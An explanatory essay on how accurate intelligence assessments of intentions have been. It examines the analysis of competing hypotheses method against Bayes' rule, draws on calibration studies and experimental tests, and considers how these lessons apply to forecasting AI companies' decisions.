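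The count of zero was also wrong. The Soviet Union had secretly stationed medium-range missiles in East Germany for a few months in 1959, but historians did not establish this until some forty years later. When the actors in a reference class hide what they do, the absence of known precedents is weaker evidence than it appears.

Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a prior of zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. A prior of 1 in 22 (odds of 1 to 21) would rise to even odds after two independent reports, each about 4.6 times as likely if the missiles were there as if they were not.

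Kent's board had not put the chance at zero, but it would reopen an estimate only if new evidence was firm and indicated a significant departure from the earlier judgment. Changing a "probably" to an "almost certainly" did not qualify. Kent argued that without this rule the board would be rewriting its papers daily, and he doubted that a softer wording in early October would have led the government to act. He may be right about that, but under such a rule several weak reports can each be too slight to reopen the estimate, even though together they would justify a large change. An analyst who keeps a running probability avoids this problem by adjusting it a little at a time.

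An analyst who tries to correct for false alarms or missed attacks can easily make the opposite error. An analyst who has raised two false alarms learns that war is rare and starts to explain away the next military build-up. After a surprise attack, the same analyst may start to interpret every exercise as preparation for an invasion.

### What do the counts show?

Estimating how often such assessments are right requires collecting a large set of judgments, rather than a handful of cases, and scoring them all. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, did this for 1,514 forecasts that Middle East and Africa analysts made in their ordinary work at Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which briefs the government's leaders. In *Policy Options*, Mandel gives the example of a judgment that two countries were very unlikely (a 1 in 10 chance) to decide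 on an offensive war in the next six months.

The analysts discriminated well, meaning that they gave high probabilities to things that happened and low ones to things that did not, and senior analysts did this better than junior ones. They were also very well calibrated, meaning that events they gave a 75% chance happened about 75% of the time. Their errors were mostly due to underconfidence, with likely events happening more often than their probabilities implied and unlikely events less often. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policy. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* cites the forecasts as explaining 76% of the variance in outcomes, much better than earlier research had found.

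Tetlock and Mellers doubted that the comparison with earlier research was fair. Philip Tetlock's own studies, in which experts did badly, had often asked about events five or more years away, while 59% of the Canadian forecasts looked less than six months ahead and 96% less than a year. Many of the Canadian forecasts may also have been easy, as it is easy to predict that two peaceful neighbours will stay at peace for a few months. The Brier score, the standard measure here, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who says 90% and is right scores 0.01, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. More than half of the Canadian forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, so the analysts had been nearly certain and right.

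Mandel and Barnes took up the objection in a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, which examined 3,622 forecasts and could score 2,013 of them. They again found good calibration and underconfidence. The analysts did no worse on the key judgments that their reports put up front, where they should have done worse if easy questions explained the result. This answers part of the criticism, but nearly all the evidence for good performance still concerns the near future.

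Officials' unaided hunches are much worse. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Jeffrey Friedman collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials, mostly from NATO countries and their partners. Most of the questions concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. They were badly overconfident and especially prone to believe false statements. Two minutes of training reduced the problem significantly.

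The Canadian and NATO results are compatible because Friedman measured quick answers to a survey, while the Canadian analysts wrote reports for which their superiors would hold them accountable. A minister who feels sure about a chief executive after one meeting is more like the officials Friedman surveyed.

Nuclear weapons programmes are the other subject on which researchers have tallied past assessments, and the tallies conflict. Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount studied US estimates of 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to build the bomb. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of their 2014 study, found that the United States had overestimated programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right. Koch, in *Weapons grade*, reported Montgomery's tally in 2010 as nine overestimates in 16 cases, or 56%. Montgomery mostly blamed existing policy. For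 instance, warnings about North Korea's uranium enrichment became more serious as its relations with the United States worsened, and he thought them dubious. Later in 2010, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a new enrichment plant. The plant shows that a case scored as an error can later look different, though it does not prove that the earlier warnings were sound.

Alex Bollfrass, writing in Good Authority, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from his own archival research. He found that US and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, that continental European services were wrong in half of theirs, and that since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. Part of the conflict probably arises because the researchers counted different things. Montgomery and Mount scored whole countries, all of which had tried to build weapons, while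 Bollfrass scored individual estimates. Under his method, an agency that tracked a programme correctly for ten years and made one mistake could score very well.

Both of these studies mix what states wanted with what they could build. Nicholas Miller isolated intentions in *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021), which scored 199 US judgments from 1957 to 1966 about whether foreign countries were seeking nuclear weapons or would seek them. Close to 80% were right. But according to the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*, predictions that a country would go nuclear were right only 44% of the time in 1957–58, compared with 84% in 1960–66. Only 6 of the 14 judgments that analysts expressed as certainties in 1957–58 came true.

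The analysts were right in 21 of the 43 judgments from 1957–58, while answering "no" every time would have been right in 25. They had ignored how rarely countries go through with building a bomb. Miller attributes the later improvement to learning from these failures. He considered other explanations, including new spy satellites, but the satellites were mostly photographing other countries, and a picture of a reactor doesn't usually show what its owner intends to do with it.

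### Why famous failures mislead

Miller's percentages can be turned back into counts, which give a complete two-by-two table of warnings and outcomes:

| | Country sought weapons | Country did not |
|---|---|---|
| **US analysts judged that it would** | 57 | 26 |
| **US analysts judged that it would not** | 17 | 99 |

Many of the cases people remember come from the bottom left of such a table, where an agency gave reassurance and the event then happened, as with Cuba and the 1973 war. Iraq in 2002 was a false alarm and belongs at the top right, but false alarms usually become famous only when a government acts on them. Hardly anyone writes books about the 99 occasions when analysts correctly said that nothing would happen. A reader who knew only the 17 misses would conclude that these analysts' reassurance was worthless, when it was right 85% of the time.

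Studying only failures also gives a false idea of which evidence matters. After a surprise attack, investigators search the files and find warning signs. To learn whether a sign was diagnostic, they would also have to check how often it appeared in years when no attack followed. Egypt's military exercises before the October 1973 war look like an obvious warning in hindsight, but much less so when compared with all the earlier exercises that ended without an attack.

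Counts have their own biases, however. Abbot Smith once tried to calculate how often US estimates were right, and gave up. He guessed that twenty years of them contained at least 25,000 separate judgments, most of them so easy that a score of 95% would mean little. Miller had to leave out about a fifth of the judgments he found as too vague to score, because they were only about what "could" or "might" happen. Smith also noted that a great many estimates are conditional. For example, a prediction of how other countries would respond to an American action can't be checked if the United States never takes it.

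A warning can also prevent the event that would have proved it right. If Biden's publicity had persuaded Putin to call off the invasion in February 2022, many people would have remembered the American estimate as a false alarm, like the one over Iraq. Elazar's alert in the spring of 1973 could conceivably have dissuaded Sadat from attacking then.

So the famous failures make intelligence look worse than it is, while the large counts probably make it look better. Neither gives an error rate for questions that are both hard and important. Miller's study comes closest, because its judgments were about intentions on a serious matter and often concerned events years ahead. But its 199 judgments cover only 35 countries and groupings, many of them assessed repeatedly, so they amount to far fewer than 199 independent tests.

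### What carries over to companies?

Kent listed four reasons why analysts can usually predict what a foreign leader will do: the leader is sane, cannot take the decision alone on a whim, knows the country's traditional interests, and is well informed. Analysts can check companies against the same list. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so he can change policy on his own more easily than the head of a company with an independent board. A chief executive who hears about safety problems only from people whose bonuses depend on the launch may sincerely plan to stop if a certain danger appears, but never be told that it has.

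Analysts could make the same mistake about AI developers that they made about Cuba and Ukraine. Whether a developer releases a model with a known serious flaw will depend on what its executives believe about the flaw, the customers and the courts, and pressure from a rival's launch can lead them to misjudge all three. An analyst who rules out a release because lawsuits and lost customers would cost more than a delay may well be right about the costs and still mispredict the decision.

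Bollfrass found that intelligence about nuclear programmes tended to be better where international inspection was stricter, even when inspectors checked only the facilities a country had declared. Bollfrass also found that analysts learned from the restrictions governments refused to accept, because a refusal hinted at the options a government wanted to keep. The commitments an AI company declines may likewise be more informative than the ones it signs, although the company may have declined only because its lawyers found the wording too loose.

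Assessing AI developers differs from assessing states in other ways. An army preparing to invade has to move tanks and hospitals to the border, where satellites can photograph them, whereas a company can decide in a single meeting to shorten its safety testing without any change visible from outside. The Canadian analysts also had secret sources and years of experience with the countries they covered, while most people who assess AI developers have neither. But companies make decisions more often than states start wars. A developer may release several models a year, and each release lets observers compare a prediction with what happened. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) notes that most intelligence organisations do not routinely track their accuracy, so a small group that published and scored its predictions about AI companies would be doing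 more to measure its accuracy than most of those organisations do.

Such a record would cover routine choices, so it would provide little evidence of what a company would do if it believed that its newest model could cause a catastrophe. Forecasters of nuclear weapons use have the same difficulty. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) observes that accurate calibration would require a large number of nuclear uses and near misses, which fortunately don't exist. Good scores on release dates are some evidence that an analyst is careful, but they don't test whether the analyst understands how a frightened board behaves.

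A government's own actions may also affect the intentions it is trying to assess. A chapter of the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a retrospective on its analysis of the Soviet Union, criticises US estimates for almost never recognising that Soviet intentions might depend on what the United States did. A government assessing whether AI companies will keep their voluntary promises would make the same mistake if it ignored its own influence on them. The companies will watch for signs that it plans to legislate, and a company that expects a law next year has different reasons for keeping its promises than one that expects none.

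## How does the analysis of competing hypotheses work?

In June 1993 the United States fired cruise missiles at the headquarters of Iraq's intelligence service in response to a plot to kill former President George H. W. Bush. American analysts then had to judge whether Saddam Hussein would retaliate. Heuer used this question about intentions to illustrate ACH, with evidence he made up for the example.

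### The eight steps

The first step is to list the hypotheses. Heuer recommended that analysts with different backgrounds do this together and hear every idea, however remote, before judging any of them. People are poor at thinking of all the possibilities, and the later steps cannot select a hypothesis that nobody proposed. The three hypotheses in his Iraq example are that Iraq will not retaliate, that it will sponsor some minor terrorist actions, and that it is planning a major terrorist attack, perhaps on a CIA installation.

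Analysts often have to shorten the list, since more than seven hypotheses may be unmanageable. Heuer warned them to drop a hypothesis only when evidence counts against it, not merely because nothing supports it yet. French military intelligence had a similar rule before the Second World War, according to *Weighing the Evidence* (Davies and Gustafson, 2017). Its officers listed everything Germany might do and struck out an option only if definite information suggested that the Germans had rejected it. Kenneth Strong, a British officer who visited them in 1939 and 1940, complained that they often seemed reluctant to give up even glaring improbabilities. Strong distrusted formal methods, and his is the only known account. But his complaint is believable, because definite information about what an enemy has ruled out is rare.

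Next, analysts list the evidence, including their own assumptions about the other side and anything they would expect to see but haven't seen. In 1998 US agencies reported no indication that India would soon test a nuclear weapon, and India then tested several. Heuer argued that analysts should have asked whether they could expect to see any signs if India was hiding its preparations. Suppose India had an 80% chance of hiding them. Seeing nothing would then be 0.8 times as likely if a test was coming as if it was not, so an analyst who first put the chance of a test at 50% should have lowered it only to 44%.

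The third step is to draw a matrix, with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst rates one item of evidence at a time against every hypothesis. Here a plus means consistent, a minus means inconsistent and a double minus means strongly inconsistent.

| Evidence (invented) | No retaliation | Minor terrorist actions | Major terrorist attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saddam says publicly that he will not retaliate | + | + | + |
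| Iraq launched no terrorist offensive during the 1991 Gulf War | + | + | − |
| Assumption: Iraq does not want to provoke another US attack | + | + | − |
| Iraq's radio broadcasts to its agents become longer or more frequent | − | + | + |
| Iraq instructs its embassies to take extra security precautions | − | + | + |
| Assumption: failing to retaliate would cost Saddam too much face | −− | + | + |
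| **Inconsistency score** | **−4** | **0** | **−2** |

Saddam's statement fits all three hypotheses, because he might promise restraint and attack anyway. The broadcasts are diagnostic, meaning they help distinguish between the hypotheses, because they are more likely if Iraq is planning an attack.

The bottom row comes from later versions of ACH. As Mandel and colleagues describe them, analysts rate each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), then add up only the negative ratings to get the inconsistency score. If each minus counts as −1 and the double minus as −2, the "no retaliation" column scores −1 − 1 − 2 = −4.

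In the fourth step, analysts delete evidence that doesn't help distinguish between the hypotheses, such as Saddam's statement, but keep a separate record of it. They also reword, split or merge the hypotheses, and add anything that is influencing their thinking but isn't yet on the list.

Analysts wait until the fifth step to read down the columns and judge each hypothesis as a whole. They look first for hypotheses they can reject. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely, which in the example is minor terrorist actions. Heuer called this ranking rough because some evidence matters more than the rest.

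The sixth step is to ask how far the conclusion depends on a few items that might be wrong. "No retaliation" comes last largely because of the assumption about losing face. If Saddam could tell Iraqis that he had stood up to America, that row should be removed, and "no retaliation" would rise to −2, level with a major attack. The embassies might also have been preparing for another American strike, which is just as likely if Iraq plans no revenge. Removing that minus too would raise "no retaliation" to −1, so changing two debatable judgments is enough to put it ahead of a major attack. As far as anyone outside knows, Iraq did not retaliate. Because the evidence here is invented, that outcome doesn't test ACH, but it is a reason to be wary of assumptions about a leader's pride.

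In the seventh step, analysts report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the ones they think are wrong. Heuer noted that "probably true" could mean anything from 55% to 85%, which leaves a 15% to 45% chance that a decision based on it will go wrong. In the last step, analysts name indicators, which are observable events that would shift the assessment, such as Iraqi agents watching an American embassy. Naming these events in advance makes it harder for analysts to explain them away later.

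### Why count the evidence against a hypothesis?

Heuer designed ACH to counter the habit of accepting the first answer that seems good enough, which decision researchers call satisficing. An analyst with a hunch checks whether the available information supports it and stops if it does. But the same information often supports other answers too. A high temperature, for example, is good evidence that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. Similarly, most of the Egyptian troop movements of 1973 were consistent with either an attack or an exercise.

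To fill in the matrix, the analyst has to compare every item of evidence with every hypothesis. Few people can do that in their heads with five hypotheses and twenty items. Analysts who fill one in often find that their judgment depends on two or three items rather than on all the reporting they thought had persuaded them.

Concentrating on the minuses is meant to guard against confirmation bias. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) list several forms of this bias, including drawing conclusions from supporting evidence while ignoring conflicting evidence, and remaining too confident in a hypothesis after the evidence for it is discredited. ACH plausibly helps with the first. It offers less protection against biased interpretation, because an analyst who already favors one hypothesis also fills in the cells. Someone who is sure that Saddam will attack can rate almost any broadcast as a sign of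 it.

Heuer also appealed to the scientific practice of trying to refute hypotheses rather than confirm them, though he accepted that intuitive judgment could not fully follow it. Mandel and colleagues suspect that this misreads the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that observations can refute a universal scientific theory but never prove it. For example, one black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans could prove. But "Iran is developing a nuclear weapon" is a claim about one country at one time, and hardly any single observation would rule it out.

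Some observations come close to refuting a claim of this kind. The spy-plane photographs of October 1962 nearly refuted the hypothesis that there were no Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Bayes' rule covers such cases without a special rule, because evidence that is nearly impossible under a hypothesis has a likelihood ratio near zero and reduces the hypothesis's probability to almost zero. But when evidence only weakens a hypothesis, there is no reason to count it and ignore equally strong evidence in the hypothesis's favor. If only two hypotheses are possible, evidence against one is evidence for the other.

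### A case where the score picks the wrong hypothesis

Mandel and colleagues give an example with five items of evidence. Hypothesis A gets ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and hypothesis B gets 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. A's inconsistency score is −2 and B's is −1, so ACH ranks B above A, although four of the five items fit A very well and little evidence supports B.

To see what Bayes' rule would make of this, we need to turn the ratings into probabilities. The ones below are illustrative.

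| Item | Rating for A | Rating for B | Probability if A is true | Probability if B is true | Likelihood ratio, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 5 | −2 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| **Combined** | **−2** | **−1** | **0.066** | **0.026** | **2.5** |

If the items are independent, an analyst can multiply the probabilities in each column, and the evidence favours A by about 2.5 to 1. An analyst who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now give A a 71% chance.

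ACH goes wrong because it gives B no penalty for the first four items, all of which were less likely under B than under A. Adding up only negative numbers isn't the mistake, since Bayes' rule also works that way with logarithms. The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and negative otherwise, so each hypothesis gets a penalty for every item that it did not make certain. In base 2, A's penalties are 0.15 for each of the first four items and 3.32 for the fifth, or 3.93 in all. B's are 1 for each of the three items that had an even chance under B, 0.51 for the third item and 1.74 for the fifth, or 5.25 in all. The difference is 1.32, and 2 to the power of 1.32 is 2.5, the same answer as before.

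This flaw favors vague hypotheses. "Minor terrorist actions" has no minuses in the Iraq matrix partly because it lies between the extremes, and it is hard to think of anything Iraq might do that would be strongly inconsistent with it. The hypothesis that an AI company will strike some balance between safety and profit would do well for the same reason. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis compatible with almost anything has to spread its probability over many outcomes, so it becomes less likely relative to any rival that more precisely predicted what happened.

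ACH could still be right about B. If the fifth item had a probability of 0.01 under A instead of 0.1, the evidence would favour B by 4 to 1. At about 0.04, it would favour neither. An analyst might reasonably write −2 in any of these cases, and so cannot tell from the scores alone which hypothesis the evidence favours.

### What does "consistent" mean?

ACH does not clearly define consistency. Mandel and colleagues point out that a rating might mean the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, or just a feeling that the two resemble each other.

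Even people who know the mathematics can fall into this confusion. In *Extending Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses Method to Support Complex Decision Analysis*, Valtorta, Huhns and colleagues (2005) built a matrix for an imaginary terrorist threat to Iran's oil industry. Four of the hypotheses name different targets, and the fifth is that there will be no attack. The seven items of evidence include an intercepted discussion among suspected terrorists and facts such as how much oil a refinery can produce. "No attack" gets a minus on all seven, more than any other hypothesis. A refinery's capacity may help analysts guess which target terrorists would choose, but it is the same whether or not anyone plans to bomb it, so its likelihood ratio on whether there will be an attack is about 1. In this matrix a minus seems to mean "does not support" rather than "would be surprising". The matrix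 was only an example for their software, but an analyst who filled in a real one this way would dismiss "no attack" for no good reason.

*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic* (Pope and Jøsang, 2005) retells a related example from two researchers at the MITRE Corporation. Analysts detect krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country and, because they regard it as a sign of uranium enrichment, conclude that the country probably has a nuclear programme. But oil producers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 20 such countries enriches uranium, and that analysts would detect krypton in 90% of those that do and 50% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is only 1.8, so detecting krypton raises the probability of enrichment from 5% to about 9%.

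A careful user of ACH would notice that krypton fits both hypotheses and delete it, which is nearly right. But the matrix has no set place for the base rate of 1 in 20. Analysts could give it its own row, since ACH lets them list assumptions as evidence, but a single minus would look the same whether the prior probability was 1 in 3 or 1 in 1,000. The same problem affects the "no attack" hypothesis, which has a high prior probability because on most days nobody attacks an oil refinery.

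Heuer himself offered most of the remedy for the problem of definition. He suggested that analysts who wanted to use numbers ask, for each cell, how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. British government guidance on ACH includes much the same question. An analyst who answers it with a number is estimating a likelihood, which Bayes' rule requires, and then has little reason to go back to pluses and minuses.

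### One report counted five times

Likelihood ratios may be multiplied only if the items of evidence are independent. Suppose one source makes a claim that is three times as likely if a hypothesis is true as if it is false, and four other reports repeat it. Together, the five should still have a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 75%. Treating them as independent gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243, which raises it to 99.6%. The same error occurs in ACH when five rows repeat one claim, because they add −5 to the rival hypothesis's score instead of −1.

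A matrix with a row for each report would have made British intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 invasion look like broad agreement, even though some of it was second-hand. Davies and Gustafson, at Brunel University, built a classroom exercise around the six main human sources described in an official 2004 review. On stocks of chemical and biological agents, one source could report only what he had heard from others in his circle in Baghdad, where it was apparently "common knowledge" that Iraq was producing chemical weapons. Another had been reliable on other subjects but was now passing on reports from his own contacts, one of whom seems to have been behind the claim that Iraq could use such weapons within 45 minutes.

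An analyst can reduce the problem by tracing each report to its origin and giving each origin one row. This is harder when pieces of evidence share a cause rather than a source. In the Iraq matrix, the radio broadcasts and the embassy precautions might both follow from one order to prepare for another American strike. Valtorta and colleagues note that a matrix cannot represent such links, a limitation they consider especially serious for rumours and deception.

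### Is it fair to treat ACH as a calculator?

Heuer would have objected to judging ACH by its arithmetic. He wrote, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." He wanted the matrix to organise an analyst's thoughts and leave an audit trail, so that others could see how the analyst had reached a conclusion and where they disagreed. Two analysts arguing about Iraq may discover from the matrix that they agree about everything except whether Saddam could risk losing face, and can then look for evidence on that.

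I think this defence is partly right. The counterexample targets a scoring rule that came later, and an analyst who thought about the five items would probably notice that A explains more. But Heuer encouraged analysts to treat pluses as "far less significant" than minuses, so the rule is a fair, if crude, reading of him.

Letting analysts overrule the matrix is also risky. Heuer says that analysts who disagree with the result must have left something out, and tells them to go back and add it. Doing so may reveal a hidden assumption, but it also lets a stubborn analyst keep adding rows until their preferred hypothesis wins. The finished matrix won't show which rows were added late unless someone has kept the earlier versions.

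ACH also takes a lot of work. Seven hypotheses and thirty items of evidence make 210 cells, many of which have no effect on the conclusion. The philosopher Tim van Gelder, who has made this criticism, prefers to map the arguments for and against each hypothesis, including those about whether a piece of evidence is any good.

Heuer expected analysts to become less confident as they took alternative hypotheses more seriously. That would help the overconfident officials Friedman surveyed, but it might worsen the underconfidence of analysts like the Canadian ones Mandel and Barnes studied.

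Supporters of ACH claim that it makes analysis more accurate as well as tidier, and experiments can test the claim about accuracy. Heuer said that it increases the odds of getting the right answer, and a US government handbook calls it "highly effective" when analysts have a large amount of data.

### Bayesian and software versions

Several researchers have tried to fix the calculation while keeping the matrix. The simplest change is to give less weight to doubtful evidence. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020) describes a version in which analysts also rate how credible each item is. Heuer helped the Palo Alto Research Center develop free software for doing this. The adjustment makes sense in Bayesian terms. Suppose an honest source would make a certain report 90% of the time if a hypothesis is true and 10% of the time if it is false, which gives a likelihood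 ratio of 9. If there is an even chance that the source is just guessing, and a guesser would make the report half the time, those figures become 70% and 30%, and the ratio falls to 2.3.

Valtorta and colleagues turn the matrix into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows join related variables and each variable has a table of probabilities. In the matrix for their oil example, the existence of a pipeline across the border was marked only with a plus for the hypothesis that terrorists would bomb a pipeline. In the network it has a probability of 0.7 if they will and 0.01 if they won't, a likelihood ratio of 70. That ratio is odd, because the pipeline exists either way, so the software does not remove the confusion about consistency. The network also requires prior probabilities. It can account for echoes as well. If five reports repeat a single original, an analyst can draw them as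 branches of it, and they then add little once the original is known.

The drawback is that someone has to supply all the numbers. Valtorta and colleagues propose starting with the same probability, one divided by the number of items, for every item under every hypothesis where the matrix has a plus or a minus. The analyst is meant to replace these placeholders, since leaving them unchanged would erase the difference between a plus and a minus. When they published, they had not yet tried the system on real intelligence work.

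Pope and Jøsang ask analysts for base rates, and for how likely each item of evidence would be if a hypothesis were true and if it were false. Their software, ShEBA, then calculates how diagnostic the item is, so analysts don't have to judge this separately. It uses subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. This lets an analyst distinguish between having no idea whether Saddam fears losing face and having good reasons to put the chance at 50%. *An evidential model for the analysis of competing hypotheses* describes a model with a similar aim that automates part of the process.

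*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), describes a method that needs no probabilities. It converts the Iraq matrix into a map of arguments that a computer can evaluate, in which each plus supports a hypothesis and each minus attacks one. "Minor terrorist actions" is acceptable on every reading of the map. On some readings, "no retaliation" and "major terrorist attack" are both acceptable too, although they cannot both be true. The map allows this because nothing in it makes the hypotheses mutually exclusive, and Dstl leaves open whether adding such a constraint would be useful. With probabilities, no such constraint has to be added, because the probabilities of competing hypotheses must add up to 100%, so raising one lowers the others.

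The version of the analysis of competing hypotheses closest to assessing intentions is a program that predicts what a particular person will decide. In *APOLLO*, Sticha, Buede and Rees describe how an analyst builds a Bayesian network from the person's situation, personality and culture, and sees how much each contributes to the prediction. This approach works better for a dictator such as Saddam than for a company with a divided board, where the analyst would need to model each director and how they vote.

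## Does the method make analysts more accurate?

Experiments so far give little evidence that ACH makes people more accurate. In most of them, people who used it did about as well as people who worked however they liked, and in some they did slightly worse. But there are only a handful of experiments, most are small, and none involved the plans of a real government or company, so the method's supporters can fairly say that the question is still open.

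In a typical experiment, researchers randomly split people into two groups, give both the same problem and teach ACH to only one group. They can score accuracy only if the problem has a known answer. When it doesn't, they have usually measured confirmation bias instead, assuming that less biased analysts will be right more often. That is plausible, but someone can weigh each item of evidence fairly and still combine the items badly.

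### The earliest tests

Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, compared ACH with less formal analysis in a paper published in January 2000. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reported that he found a significant advantage for ACH. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), called the same results mixed, because ACH helped analysts find the correct answer to one of his problems but not to another.

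Cheikes and his co-authors then devised a larger problem. They asked 24 employees of a research company to judge why a gun turret on the battleship USS Iowa had exploded in April 1989. The three hypotheses were that a crewman had rammed the powder bags in too hard, that static electricity had caused a spark, and that someone had planted a device. Participants received 60 items of evidence in four batches. The early batches favoured ramming and sabotage, but the researchers thought the full set best supported static electricity. Twelve people used ACH and rated each item as they read it. The other twelve read the evidence without using ACH and filled in the ratings at the end.

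The researchers measured bias by checking whether people who were confident in a hypothesis after one batch of evidence rated the next batch as stronger support for it. The correlation was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Half of the participants had worked as intelligence analysts, and for them ACH made no significant difference (0.30 with it, 0.18 without). Among the rest, the correlation was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without.

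This last result is the best evidence that ACH reduces confirmation bias, but it comes from seven people who used the method and five who did not. The significance test also counted each person nine times, once for every combination of hypothesis and batch, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Even if the effect is real, it applies to novices, and agencies mostly want the method for analysts.

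ACH had one other effect. People sometimes treated an item as evidence about a hypothesis on which, in the researchers' view, it had no bearing. Without ACH, they mistook such items for support 61 times out of 78. With ACH, they did so 53 times out of 101, so their errors were more evenly balanced but no less common. Neither group ended up favouring static electricity. Nobody has conclusively established why the turret exploded, so the experiment can't show who was right. (The journal version, published in 2008, lists Paul Lehner as first author, and later papers usually cite it under his name.)

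### Fifty analysts and four tribes

The most informative test of accuracy used the exercise with four fictional tribes. Mandel and colleagues randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts, who had 14 months' experience on average, to two groups of 25. One group received half a day of training in ACH and then had to follow its eight steps. The other group could use any approach and received the training only after the experiment.

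The analysts read about a man captured in a region where the four tribes live. They learned what share of the population belongs to each tribe, how common twelve features are in each (such as speaking a certain language or having a job), and which of those features the man has. He had taken a truth serum, so the analysts could rule out lies. If the features are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives an exact answer, shown in the last column below.

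| Tribe | Share of the population | Probability from the twelve features alone | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 36% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 33% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 15% | 31% |

The third column applies Bayes' rule as if the four tribes were equally common. On the features alone, the man is slightly more likely to be Acanda than Conda. But there are six times as many Conda as Acanda, so Conda is the correct answer. An analyst who weighed all twelve features perfectly but ignored the base rates would have picked Acanda, which is the least likely of the four tribes once the base rates are included.

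Mandel and colleagues scored the probabilities that the analysts gave afterwards. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, examined the notes that the same people wrote while solving the problem. The main results from both papers are:

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (correct sum: 100%) | 177% | 154% |
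| Chose the correct tribe as most likely | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the features | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on a few assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |

The average error is the typical gap between an analyst's probability and the correct one, so 0.26 means 26 percentage points. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval ranging from a 2-point decrease in error with ACH to an 11-point increase. The experiment was too small to show that ACH did harm, but it makes a large benefit on this problem unlikely.

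Mandel and colleagues also tested how well analysts ranked the hypotheses. This matters because a supporter could object that ACH is meant to produce rankings, not exact probabilities. The average correlation between an analyst's ranking and the correct one was 0.29 with ACH and 0.24 without. Both are low, and the difference is not meaningful.

Both groups did badly. An analyst who answered 25% for every tribe would have had an average error of about 13 points, and one who gave each tribe's share of the population and ignored the other evidence would have had an average error of about 10. Much of the analysts' error arose because their probabilities added up to far more than 100%. After the researchers corrected for this, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

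ACH clearly helped analysts with only one thing, which was judging how useful evidence is. Analysts rated how useful each feature was for identifying the man's tribe, and the researchers compared these ratings with how much each feature improved the chance of a correct guess. The correlation was 0.68 for analysts who used ACH and 0.17 for those who didn't. This makes sense, because the method requires analysts to compare each item of evidence with every hypothesis.

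But it didn't help them reach the right answer. Among analysts who had not used ACH, those who judged usefulness better also made smaller errors, whereas among ACH users the two were almost unrelated. Mandel and colleagues suggest that ACH draws attention to one row of the matrix at a time and then gives analysts only a crude rule for combining the rows. They had not predicted this pattern, and each group had 25 people, so another experiment would need to confirm it.

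### Did the analysts use the method properly?

Only 5 of the 25 analysts in the ACH group judged each tribe only by the evidence against it, as the method requires. Nineteen added up the evidence on both sides, and one counted only the evidence in favour. These analysts had just taken the course and had the instructions in front of them, so agencies can hardly expect better compliance from someone who took it three years ago. That weakens the objection, which supporters could raise, that the experiment tested a partly followed version of ACH. Dhami and colleagues cite an earlier study in which army intelligence officers also resisted using ACH, despite training and repeated instructions.

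Following the rule wouldn't have solved the problem anyway. If an analyst enters −2 wherever only 10% of a tribe would match the man on a feature, −1 wherever 25% would, and a neutral or positive rating everywhere else, each of the four tribes has an inconsistency score of −7. Even a correctly completed matrix therefore doesn't distinguish the most likely tribe from the least likely one. In practice, 20 of the 25 ACH users ranked at least two tribes equal, compared with 3 of the 16 other analysts whose rankings could be checked.

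This also shows that the problem was awkward for ACH, because the evidence was finely balanced and the base rates were very unequal. Dhami and colleagues acknowledge that the method departs from Bayes' rule in such conditions. Ignoring the base rates would have done no harm if they had been equal. A fairer test would use a range of problems, including some in which one or two items of evidence nearly rule out a hypothesis. Still, unequal base rates are normal in intelligence work, where most threats don't lead to attacks.

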